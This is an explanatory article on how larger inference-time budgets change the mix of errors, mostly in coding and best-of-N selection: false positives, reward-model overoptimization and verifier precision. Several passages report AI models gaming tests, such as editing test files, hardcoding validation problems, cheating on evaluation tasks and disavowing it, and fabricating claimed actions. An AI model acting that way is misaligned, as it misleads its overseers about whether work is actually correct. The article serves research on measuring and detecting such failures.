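# How larger inference-time budgets change the kinds of error AI models make

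## Inference-time budgets and kinds of error

The inference-time budget is the computation a trained language model uses on one task. The model can use more by writing many answers instead of one, searching through partial solutions, or reasoning at length before answering. Researchers measure the budget in samples, search steps or reasoning tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and many papers call it "test-time compute". A larger budget usually lowers the error rate, but the error rate doesn't measure what kinds of error remain.

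A larger inference-time budget could lower a model's error rate and leave mostly errors that nobody has noticed. In programming, this would happen if the larger budget repaired most of the programs that fail their tests but none of the programs that pass and are still wrong. Passing unit tests is only a proxy for working code, as Rogero points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). For example, one version of a program that counts the days between two dates might fail two of its ten tests, while another passes all ten but is off by one whenever the interval contains a 29 February, because none of the ten test intervals does. A programmer who sees the two failures will go back to the code, but one who sees ten passes has a reason to stop looking.

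Several papers make a similar distinction but define it differently. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) contrasts a software tool that returns an explicit error with one that returns a plausible wrong value. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts a failure as visible if the user noticed it and reacted. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls a coding agent's failure silent when it evades the standard checks, as when a patch passes its unit tests but leaves out a security requirement. Under all three definitions, visibility depends on who or what is checking, just as an eleventh test would catch the leap-year bug that the first ten miss.

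### Ways to spend more

The simplest way to use a larger inference-time budget is to sample the model many times on the same prompt, with some randomness so that the answers differ, and keep one answer. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem. No attempt has access to any other, so the ten-thousandth comes from the same distribution as the first. *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) describes such parallel sampling as scaling in width, and longer chains of reasoning as scaling in depth.

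Guided search scores work before it is complete. In beam search, a common version, the model proposes several next steps, a scorer ranks the partial solutions, and the system extends only the best few and repeats. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) classifies beam search and tree search as hybrids because they combine parallel exploration with sequential refinement. An agent that writes a program, runs the tests and rewrites the program to fix any failures is also doing guided search.

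Longer deliberation extends a single line of reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a blunt way to control how long a model reasons. To prolong the reasoning, the software blocks the marker that would end it and can append the word "Wait". To end the reasoning early, the software inserts that marker, and the model gives its best current answer.

The choice of method limits what can explain a change in the errors. Parallel sampling repeats the same process, so if the submitted errors look different at a thousand samples, the cause is either which answer the system kept or how it was graded. A single long deliberation produces no pool of answers to choose from, so if its errors differ from those of a short one under the same grading, the difference arose during the run itself. In guided search, both selection and the run can change the errors, because a scorer chooses which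 partial work to keep and the model then builds on it.

### The verifier and the one answer submitted

A verifier accepts, rejects or scores an output. It can be a set of unit tests, a proof checker, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), a second model acting as judge, or a vote among the samples. Verifiers differ in strictness. The checker of the proof language Lean tests every step of a formal proof, while unit tests run a program on only some inputs and can miss errors. Unit tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites of CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed. Some of those problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one.

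A verifier's mistakes are systematic too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, notes that the same plausible wrong answer tends to fool every judge, so adding a second judge can help less than expected.

Coverage, the probability that at least one of N samples is correct, is a poor guide to what a user receives, because the system may not select a correct sample. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 5%, fifty samples give coverage of about 92%. But a system that picked one of the fifty at random would still be right only 5% of the time, and a majority vote might do worse, because a right answer that appears in one sample out of twenty is seldom the most common one. Iyengar writes success as the probability that a correct candidate exists multiplied by the probability that the verifier selects it, given that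 it exists. More sampling raises the first probability, but it also makes it more likely that some wrong program will pass imperfect tests.

Published coverage figures can also include samples whose code or reasoning is wrong, because they count any sample that passes a check as correct. For code, researchers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes the tests. On mathematical word problems, Brown and colleagues checked only the final answer and ignored the reasoning that led to it.

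### Kinds of error and the evidence for them

Six labels cover most of what can go wrong.

| Label | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstention | The system declines to answer, or submits nothing | The output, plus a log that rules out a crash or a timeout |
| Honest miss | A failure that does not pretend to be a success: a plain wrong attempt, a failed test, an admission of failure | A wrong result, with no false claim of success attached |
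| False positive | Wrong work that the verifier accepts, including a correct final answer reached by invalid steps | A stricter check than the verifier, such as hidden tests or an expert reader |
| Fabricated step | An intermediate claim, source, result or check that the model presents as real and that has no basis | A record of what the model had in front of it and what it did |
| Motivated step | An intermediate step that serves a conclusion already adopted, whatever the evidence for it | A comparison run without the pull toward that conclusion |
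| Exploit | An action that obtains the score by a route that bypasses the task | A record of actions, plus a statement of what the task allowed |

The labels overlap. "False positive" describes the verifier's verdict on a piece of work, while "fabricated step", "motivated step" and "exploit" describe how the work was produced. A proof that rests on an invented lemma contains a fabricated step, but it is a false positive only if the verifier accepts it.

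The broader term "reward hacking" means raising a measured score without achieving what the score stands for. It covers both deliberate exploits and unwitting overfitting, where a search settles on whatever happens to score well. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the score itself is flawed from cases where the environment leaves a loophole open, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining such different mechanisms into one rate. The proxy-real gap measures the effect without identifying the mechanism. It is the difference between the score a system can see and optimize and its score on a hidden, fuller test.

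*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, has workable criteria for fabrication: the agent claims an action that does not appear in the trace, presents an invented identifier as real, or reports completing a task when the evidence shows otherwise. It classifies faulty logic and unchecked guesses separately. Fabrication may also occur well before the final answer. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) looks for it in the agent's plan, its tool calls and its interpretation of the results.

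None of this requires a motive. US rules on research misconduct also separate the act from the intent. Fabrication counts as misconduct only if the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, as Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* explains, and honest error does not count. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals, likewise scores made-up facts at zero unless something indicates that they were strategic.

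A motivated step is harder to establish, since a rationalization can read exactly like an argument. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, put each multiple-choice question to a model with and without a hint toward one option. If the model picks that option both times, they call the response "aligned". If it picks the option only when the hint is present, they call it "motivated". Only the run without the hint reliably distinguishes the two. Switching to the hinted option is not in itself a fault, since some of the hints are an expert's opinion, which it is reasonable to give weight to. The fault is in reasoning that argues for the option as if the hint had played no part. The model may also have switched because it recalled different facts on different occasions, a possibility raised in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025)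 that has to be ruled out.

Evaluators, by contrast, can identify an exploit without a theory of what the model understood. The US standards agency NIST wrote in November 2025 that a measurement's validity depends on the evaluator's intent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word "cheating" in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* without necessarily implying deceptive intent.

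Showing that a model used an exploit does not show that it did so deliberately, and people assume intent too easily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study of models playing chess against a strong engine. The study reasonably counted rewriting the board as a hack, but it also counted moves that were merely unexpected, on the ground that the model might be trying to confuse the engine. The model might also just have played a bad move. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) offers better evidence of intent, because models that cheated on its tasks showed awareness that users would not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. But a model's answer when asked does not establish what drove it during the task, and AISI found models' reports on their own cheating unreliable.

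*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a more useful test from Ward and colleagues, which is whether the agent would have acted differently if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. For an agent that edits a test file, this means rerunning it with the tests sure to pass and checking whether it still makes the edit.

Experiments of this sort can also provide evidence that a model's bad behaviour wasn't deliberate. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on investigating such incidents, describes a model that was asked to write a prompt to improve another model's general mathematical ability. It often hardcoded the validation problems instead. It stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of hardcoding, and the investigators attributed the original behaviour to poor judgement. That seems plausible, though a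 model that was hardcoding deliberately might also stop once it had to report it. One experiment rarely establishes a motive, and *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, calls for convergent findings from independent experiments because nobody has the ground truth about why a model acted.

### Three explanations for a change

If errors look different at a larger budget, the cause may be a selection effect. The model behaves as before, and the difference comes only from which outputs are kept. For example, when tests filter out programs that fail, the remaining errors are mostly false positives, or wrong programs that pass the tests, even if the model writes the same kinds of programs as before. Grading all the samples, including the rejected ones, would check for this effect.

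Another possible explanation is that behaviour within a run has changed. An agent that would have submitted a broken program after three attempts may start editing the tests after thirty. To show this, researchers would need to compare single runs at several budgets, labelling every run and not selecting among them. A longer run also gives the agent more chances to make the same error. If an agent had a constant 1% chance of trying an exploit at each step, about 10% of ten-step runs would contain one, as would about 63% of hundred-step runs. The longer runs would contain more exploits even though the agent was no more likely to try one at later steps.

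The remaining explanation is a change in how errors are counted. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) used a grader that recorded crashed programs as wrong answers. When the researchers re-ran 300 of those "wrong answers", 170 turned out to be crashes. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, any sign of cheating overrides the other failure labels, so a run that cheated and also timed out counts only as reward hacking. Such rules can interact with the budget. *GIM* (2026) reports that a handful of configurations with high thinking budgets returned nothing usable in 8 to 13% of attempts because of timeouts, server errors and truncation. Its scoring model treats those attempts as missing rather than wrong, so these failures are left out of the error count at the largest budgets.

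The rule for counting errors can change a study's conclusion. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested ways to stop coding agents from gaming defective tests, and counted every edit to a test file as reward hacking, whatever its outcome. By that rule, the strongest countermeasure reduced the number of runs with reward hacking from 35 to 15. But in 30 of the 35 runs without a countermeasure, the submitted solution was correct. Counting only edits that got a wrong solution accepted gives two cases without a countermeasure and three with the strongest one. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they don't show an improvement.

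### Rate and share

Error composition is the share of each kind of error among all failures. It is easy to mistake for an error rate, which is the share among all tasks. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 tasks. On a small budget it solves 600, fails openly on 360 and submits 40 false positives. On a large budget it solves 900, fails openly on 60 and again submits 40 false positives. False positives rise from 10% to 40% of failures because there are fewer open failures, but they remain at 4% of tasks.

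Accepted answers were even more reliable on the large budget than on the small one. The verifier accepted 640 answers on the small budget, of which 40 (about 6%) were wrong. On the large budget it accepted 940, of which 40 (about 4%) were wrong.

This happens in real data. In Gomez's experiment, edits to test files made up 41% of all reward hacking without a countermeasure and 79% with the strongest one, while the number of such runs more than halved. The reverse problem is reporting a share without a rate. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, reports that about 75% of failures were silent. Silent failures could be common or very rare given that figure alone.

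### The claim to test

The main claim is that, for a fixed model and set of tasks, a larger inference-time budget lowers the overall error rate but raises the share of remaining failures that pass for success. These failures may be plain false positives or may involve fabricated steps, motivated steps or exploits. A stronger claim is that the rate of such failures per task also rises. A third claim, independent of the second, is that the model's behaviour changes, so that the shift appears in unselected runs.

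The basic claim is wrong wherever all kinds of error shrink in proportion, or where the deceptive-looking kinds shrink fastest. It is also wrong if the shift disappears when the same grading rule is used at every budget. If the rate of deceptive-looking errors per task stays flat or falls, the stronger version is wrong, but the basic one can still be true. If the rejected samples contain the same mix of errors at every budget, selection is enough to explain the shift, and the behavioural version has no support.

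Researchers in a fellows programme at Anthropic sort errors differently, into systematic errors and incoherent ones, which vary from one attempt to the next. If longer reasoning mostly adds incoherent errors, it is harder to argue that the extra computation steers a model toward one particular wrong answer that looks right.

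## Resampling code until the tests pass

Programming seems well suited to a large inference-time budget because a computer can test every attempt. The system samples a program from a model, runs the tests, and samples again if the program fails. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt passed the tests on 56% of them, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. They concluded that where software can check answers automatically, raising the share of problems that at least one attempt solves directly improves performance.

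That follows only if the programs that pass are correct. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which can give different verdicts on the same program. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. Some of the model's programs left the items unordered, so they passed on some runs and failed on others. A system that resamples until a program passes can therefore stop at one that passed by chance.

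In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often programs that pass their tests are still wrong, and examined what that means for a system that keeps resampling. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, but the models it tested, such as Code Llama, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier. Its error rates no longer describe current models, but its argument applies to any model whose work is checked by imperfect tests.

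### Wrong programs that pass

HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python tasks, with a few unit tests per task. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the same tasks. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the fuller sets to determine whether a program was correct, so a program that passed the original tests but failed an added one counted as a false positive. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

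The false positives examined by hand were mostly ordinary bugs. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program did this but also converted every number to an integer, and it passed the original tests because they contained only integers. Another program sorted number words such as "three" and "one" correctly but dropped repeated words. A few cases are debatable. For one task, some programs raised an error when given an empty list, but the added tests required them to return an empty list, and the task description may not specify which is correct.

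The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. This limits how much resampling can help a weak model. With unlimited attempts, the model will eventually pass the tests on any task where it has some chance of passing, so its accuracy is the share of its passing programs that are correct. If that share is 80%, the model can never match a stronger one that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. Several of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested could not match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy, even with unlimited attempts.

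Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks than overall.

The fuller tests are also imperfect. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed a benchmark's whole test suite but failed on a newly generated input. Missed bugs like this would mean that Stroebl and colleagues undercounted false positives, while faulty added tests would mean that they overcounted them. To guard against overcounting, they removed 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the added ones, whichever model wrote it.

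Stroebl and colleagues write that weaker models produce fragile programs that "exploit the limitations of the unit tests", but their experiment contains no sign that the models did this deliberately. The models wrote each program from scratch, without feedback from the tests, and some wrong programs passed. These false positives also followed instructions about variable names, comments and line length less well than correct programs did. That looks more like carelessness than an attempt to disguise errors, though it is weak evidence either way. Stroebl and colleagues didn't investigate whether the models had seen the benchmarks in training. If the models had, some programs might fit the original tests unusually well, but that wouldn't show intent either.

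### How retrying changes the errors

A short calculation shows what resampling does to the mix of errors. Let a be the probability that a sample is correct and the tests accept it, and let s be the probability that the tests accept a sample at all, right or wrong. The system submits the first program that passes and submits nothing if all N fail. It reaches attempt k only if the tests rejected the previous k − 1 programs, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1). That attempt then yields a correct, accepted program with probability a. Adding up all N attempts gives the probability of success:

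S_N = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N − 1) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar derives the same formula for a system that draws all N samples and picks at random among those that pass. A system that takes the first passing sample succeeds equally often because the samples come in random order, so its pick is also random.

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that at least one program passes. The factor a/s is the precision of the tests, the share of passing programs that are correct. A larger N raises the probability that something passes but doesn't change the precision, so the probability of success can't exceed a/s.

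Suppose a model solves a task 5% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 2% of wrong ones. Then a = 0.05, s = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, and precision is a/s, or about 72%.

| Samples | Correct program submitted | Wrong program submitted | Nothing passes | Share of failures that passed the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 93% | 2% |
| 10 | 37% | 14% | 49% | 22% |
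| 100 | 72% | 28% | 0.1% | over 99% |

The overall failure rate falls from 95% to 28%, but almost every remaining failure is a program that passed its tests. The percentage of tasks that end in a false positive also rises, from 2% to 28%. This example therefore supports both the claim that false positives become a larger share of errors and the stronger claim that they become more frequent. It doesn't support the claim that behaviour changes, because the model is the same in every row and each wrong program has the same 2% chance of passing. The increase is purely a selection effect. Resampling replaces abstentions with submissions, and 28% of those submissions are wrong.

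Someone who receives a program is no worse off at N = 100 than at N = 1, because 72% of submitted programs are correct in both cases. But when the system fails, it nearly always reports the failure at N = 1 and almost never does at N = 100.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that resampling until the verifier accepts an answer gives an accuracy equal to the verifier's precision and takes 1/s attempts on average, or between 14 and 15 in this example. For verifiers that can be made stricter if more attempts are allowed, the paper also proves that accuracy at small budgets generally does not determine accuracy at large ones. Fixed tests pose a similar problem, because weak tests look nearly perfect when few samples are drawn. With ten samples, coverage is 40% and actual success is 37%, but with a hundred, coverage is 99% and success is 72%.

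If tests accept any wrong programs, then rejecting correct ones lowers the limit on what resampling can achieve, even though the system can try again, because wrong programs make up more of what passes. In the example above, tests that rejected half of all correct programs would cut precision from 72% to 57%. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a suite of tasks for coding agents, reports 28 defects in the suite's own verifiers, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The paper treats only the false acceptances as a possible limit on resampling.

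### Why later passes are less reliable

Precision stays constant only for a single task. Across a set of tasks, it falls as the number of samples grows, because hard tasks take more attempts and the programs that pass on them are more likely to be wrong.

The table shows averages over two hypothetical tasks, an easy one that the model solves 60% of the time and a hard one that it solves 0.5% of the time. Both use the same tests as before.

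| Samples | Correct program submitted | Wrong program submitted | Nothing passes | Precision among submitted programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 68% | 96% |
| 10 | 52% | 10% | 39% | 84% |
| 100 | 59% | 37% | 4% | 61% |

At N = 1, nearly every program that passes solves the easy task. By N = 100, almost half of the submitted programs are for the hard task, and only a fifth of those are correct. Raising N from 10 to 100 increases correct submissions by 7 percentage points and wrong ones by 28. In this case, a user who receives a program is worse off with the larger budget, even though the model and the tests are the same.

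Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests rose with the number of attempts. This surprised them at first, because each attempt is independent of earlier ones. It happened because HumanEval tasks were mostly either very easy or very hard for a given model. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and they could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

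### When to stop trying

In a coverage curve, a wrong program counts as no worse than no program, but the harm from a subtle bug in deployed software can outweigh the benefit of a correct program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, each false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and each abstention a value of 0. They replayed their 200 samples per HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders to find the number of attempts with the highest average reward. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. When the penalty for false positives is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

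The formula shows why the best number of attempts can be finite. On a single task, every attempt the system reaches has the same expected value, which is a minus the penalty for accepting a wrong program times the probability of accepting one. If that value is positive, the system should keep sampling until a program passes, and if it is negative, the system should never start. A limit between these extremes makes sense only when the task's difficulty is unknown. Each rejection is then evidence that the task is hard, and after enough rejections the next attempt is expected to do more harm than good.

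For the easy and hard tasks above, the best limit is five attempts if a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, and three if it does four times as much harm. By then the model has almost certainly passed the easy task. Stopping early leaves most hard tasks visibly unsolved.

Stroebl and colleagues built a similar model with easy and hard tasks, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama succeeded on 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% at hard ones, and the tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs. The best number of attempts was at most three. These limits depend heavily on how much harm a false positive is assumed to do, and the paper has no evidence about that harm in any real deployment. A programmer who reviews every submission might reasonably allow many more attempts than a company that deploys code automatically.

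### The 2026 reanalysis

In October 2026 Iyengar returned to the question with HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests. The HumanEval and MBPP programs came from Stroebl and colleagues, and the CodeContests programs came from Brown and colleagues. Because the analysis reused old samples, it doesn't extend the finding to newer models. For CodeContests, Iyengar ran 80,403 distinct programs, using each problem's public tests as the verifier and its full set of tests as the ground truth. On most problems no wrong programs passed the public tests, but on a few problems many did.

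Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have a higher false-positive rate, meaning that a larger share of their passing programs are wrong. Iyengar describes one result as a replication of this link, but that result concerns the share of wrong programs that pass, which is higher for stronger models. On HumanEval, that share ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

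A strong model's accepted programs can be more reliable than a weak model's even if its errors are much more likely to pass the tests and go unnoticed. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. About 12% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

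Iyengar's measure is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, so it also describes the mix of errors at a single sample. A better model can therefore shift errors toward false positives without any resampling, as a larger inference-time budget does. One likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and go wrong only on unusual inputs. Another is that a strong model may write few wrong programs except on tasks with poor tests, where they pass easily. The correlation doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

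Iyengar fitted the formula to between 8 and 64 samples per CodeContests problem. It predicted success at up to 8,192 samples fairly well, with an average error of about 2 percentage points, compared with almost 3 for a standard power-law curve. The formula assumes that samples for a given task are independent, so its predictions could be less accurate for a model that keeps producing near-copies of the same program.

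### Newer models and tests written by models

Much stronger models also write incorrect patches that pass weak tests. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 one attempt at each of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. For each passing patch, an auditing model then tried to write a new test that the patch failed and the reference solution passed. After this audit, only 58.2% of the issues still had a passing patch. The paper puts the loss at about a quarter of passing patches, but the drop from 85.0% to 58.2% is nearly a third of them. Taken at face value, these results mean that about 64% of all failures had passed the hidden tests, even without resampling.

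That figure is probably too high, because a patch can differ from the reference solution without being wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an earlier audit of 877 SWE-bench Verified patches that passed their tests. Running all of the developers' available tests showed that 68 were incorrect. Newly generated tests revealed suspicious differences from the reference solution in 260. People examined 77 of these suspicious patches and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. The true rate of false positives is therefore uncertain, but the 68 clear failures alone are about 8% of the audited patches.

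All of these studies used tests written by people or built for a benchmark. Stroebl and colleagues left open what would happen with tests written by a model, which may be the only tests available in everyday use. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, drew 64 programs per task from each of five models and had a model write the tests that selected among them. In one condition they added a false premise to the task description, which might be that the input list is never empty. They did not change the hidden tests that determined correctness.

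With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the false premise lowered the success rate of the selected programs from 85.8% to 72.0%. The system chose a wrong program despite having a correct one among the 64 candidates on 12.0% of tasks, up from 4.7%. The tests were part of the cause. Models given the premise wrote fewer tests that contradicted it. When He and colleagues removed the premise from the test-writing prompt alone and kept the same candidate programs, the system made fewer of these wrong choices.

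He and colleagues planted the misleading premise, so their numbers don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. But they do show why tests written by a model can be worse than their overall error rate implies. If the model misreads a task, it may write a wrong program and tests that share the misreading. The program is then likely to pass, and drawing more samples from the same model doesn't fix that.

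### What a proof checker removes

One way to avoid false positives is to use what Stroebl and colleagues call an oracle verifier, such as a proof checker, which never accepts an invalid proof. If s contains no wrong programs, then a = s, precision is 100%, and success is the probability that something passes. Increasing the budget then produces no false positives, and every remaining failure is an abstention.

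A perfect verifier makes the most difference on hard tasks. With 100 samples on the hard task and the tests from the earlier examples, the system returns a correct program 18% of the time and a wrong one 73% of the time. With a perfect verifier, it returns a correct program 39% of the time and no program otherwise. It returns correct programs more often because it no longer stops at a wrong one.

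So whether larger budgets shift errors toward false positives depends on the verifier. A sound proof checker prevents the shift as long as the theorem states what the user wanted, but the checker can't confirm that it does. For example, someone might specify a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this requirement, so resampling until a proof goes through would not expose the mistake in the specification.

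To test how much this matters for real software, Ma and colleagues wrote formal specifications for all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues and checked them with automatic tools and adversarial model reviewers. When Opus 4.8 received a correct specification, its patches passed the hidden tests on about 95% of issues. Also requiring a formal proof lowered the pass rate by only 0.9 points on average, so the large gap between passing the tests and being correct had almost disappeared.

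When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by a panel of models. The most common fault was leaving out part of what the issue required. An incorrect program can satisfy an incomplete specification, just as it can pass tests with poor coverage, so even a valid proof that the program meets the specification can be a false positive.

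## Selecting the highest-scoring answer

Most questions come with neither unit tests nor a proof checker. A system can still use best-of-N, which means sampling many answers, scoring each with a reward model, and returning the one with the highest score. A system that resamples until its tests pass can stop at the first answer that passes, but with best-of-N a higher score is nearly always possible, and each further sample is another chance of finding it.

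The highest score also tends to overstate the answer's quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and overpay. Likewise, an answer can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The more answers the system samples, the more likely that at least one is badly overrated.

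Suppose that 30% of a model's answers to some question are correct and score 0.8. Another 69% are plainly wrong and score 0.3. The last 1% are wrong but persuasive, at least to the reward model, and score 0.95. The system returns a correct answer if the samples include no persuasive wrong answer and at least one correct one. The probability of this is

accuracy = 0.99^N − 0.69^N

| Samples | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Persuasive share of failures |
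| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 80% |
| 100 | 37% | under 0.1% | 63% | over 99% |

Accuracy peaks at N = 10, then falls toward zero as N grows. At N = 100 the system is still right slightly more often than at N = 1, but nearly all of its failures are persuasive. Selection does more harm here than with fixed tests, whose precision on a single task stays the same as N grows.

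The reward model in this example is very good by ordinary standards. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, it ranks the correct one higher 69 times out of 70. If the system picked at random from the answers that scored at least 0.8, rather than picking the highest-scoring answer, it would be right 97% of the time at N = 100. Iyengar proves that when the system picks the highest-scoring answer, accuracy at large N depends only on the answers at the very top of the score range.

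### When more samples lower accuracy

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a formula that covers any scorer. Rank all the answers a model might give by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the share of answers at rank u that are correct. The best of N samples has rank u with probability density N·u^(N−1), so accuracy is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

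In the example, Q is 0 up to rank 0.69, 1 from there to 0.99, and 0 above that, so the expected Q of the selected answer is 0.99^N − 0.69^N. At N = 64, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of the ranking nearly half the time. A fault confined to that 1% can therefore decide the result while hardly affecting any average over all answers.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that any bounded measure of true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. True quality can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and then fall inference-time reward hacking. The hacking threshold is the point after which true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

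That is too strong. Gui and colleagues prove that the accuracy curve can't turn more times than Q does. The four curves are therefore the only possible ones if Q turns at most once, but accuracy can turn more often if Q does. In the example, suppose 0.1% of answers are correct and score 0.99, and another 29.9% are correct and score 0.8. Accuracy is then 88% at N = 10, falls to about 30% at N = 300 and rises to 95% at N = 3,000.

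Whether some finite budget is best depends on how often very large scoring errors occur. Gui and colleagues treat each score as the answer's true quality plus a random error that doesn't depend on quality. If the errors follow a bell curve, enormous ones are so rare that an extreme score most likely belongs to an excellent answer, and more samples keep helping. With somewhat fatter tails (a Laplace distribution), quality levels off. With heavy tails, an enormous error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score carries almost no information about quality. Selection then ends up no better than a random pick as samples are added, so if it ever helped, it helped most at some finite number of samples.

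If the scorer's errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones, choosing the highest-scoring answer can be worse than choosing at random, even when the errors follow a bell curve.

A more accurate scorer may only delay the decline. In one of the simulations with heavy-tailed errors, raising the correlation between score and true quality from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best number of samples from 12 to 32. An experiment with 32 samples per question also can't rule out a decline at 1,000, because a fault that affects one answer in a thousand has little effect until the number of samples is in the hundreds.

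Khalaf and colleagues propose hedging, which means picking a sample at random, with better odds for higher-scoring samples. Their method for setting the odds needs a set of answers whose true quality is known, so it works only where someone already has a better measure of quality than the reward model. They tested it on small Pythia models, using a larger reward model as a substitute for true quality.

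### Experiments with reward models

Researchers had observed this rise and fall before this theory. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Gao and colleagues' 2023 work on reward-model overoptimization, which found that the true quality of the selected answer first improves and then drops as N grows. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2021 when they used a learned verifier to select solutions to math problems.

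In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They selected among the answers with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a more varied set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

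Their remedy, "caution", lowers the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representations of ordinary answers, which the same language model wrote for GSM8K training questions. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike these, and the system subtracts a multiple of its prediction error from each answer's score. On GSM8K, accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. The paper describes this as steady improvement with N, although accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak.

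On harder questions, the system did better without the reward model. Selecting the least unusual answer scored 22.1% on BigBench-Hard at N = 512, compared with 11.0% when selecting by the combined score. It also did better on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In these cases the reward model's scores led to worse selections, and much of the benefit of caution came from counteracting them.

Gui and colleagues did not find the same decline on GSM8K. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers per question and scored them with four reward models. Accuracy dipped slightly after its peak with all four, but none of the dips was statistically distinguishable from zero. Yu, Wu and Block had also tested one of these reward models, Skywork's 1B version, and found that accuracy fell. The two tests used answers from different models, and the largest N was twice as high in the earlier test. Either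 difference could explain the disagreement.

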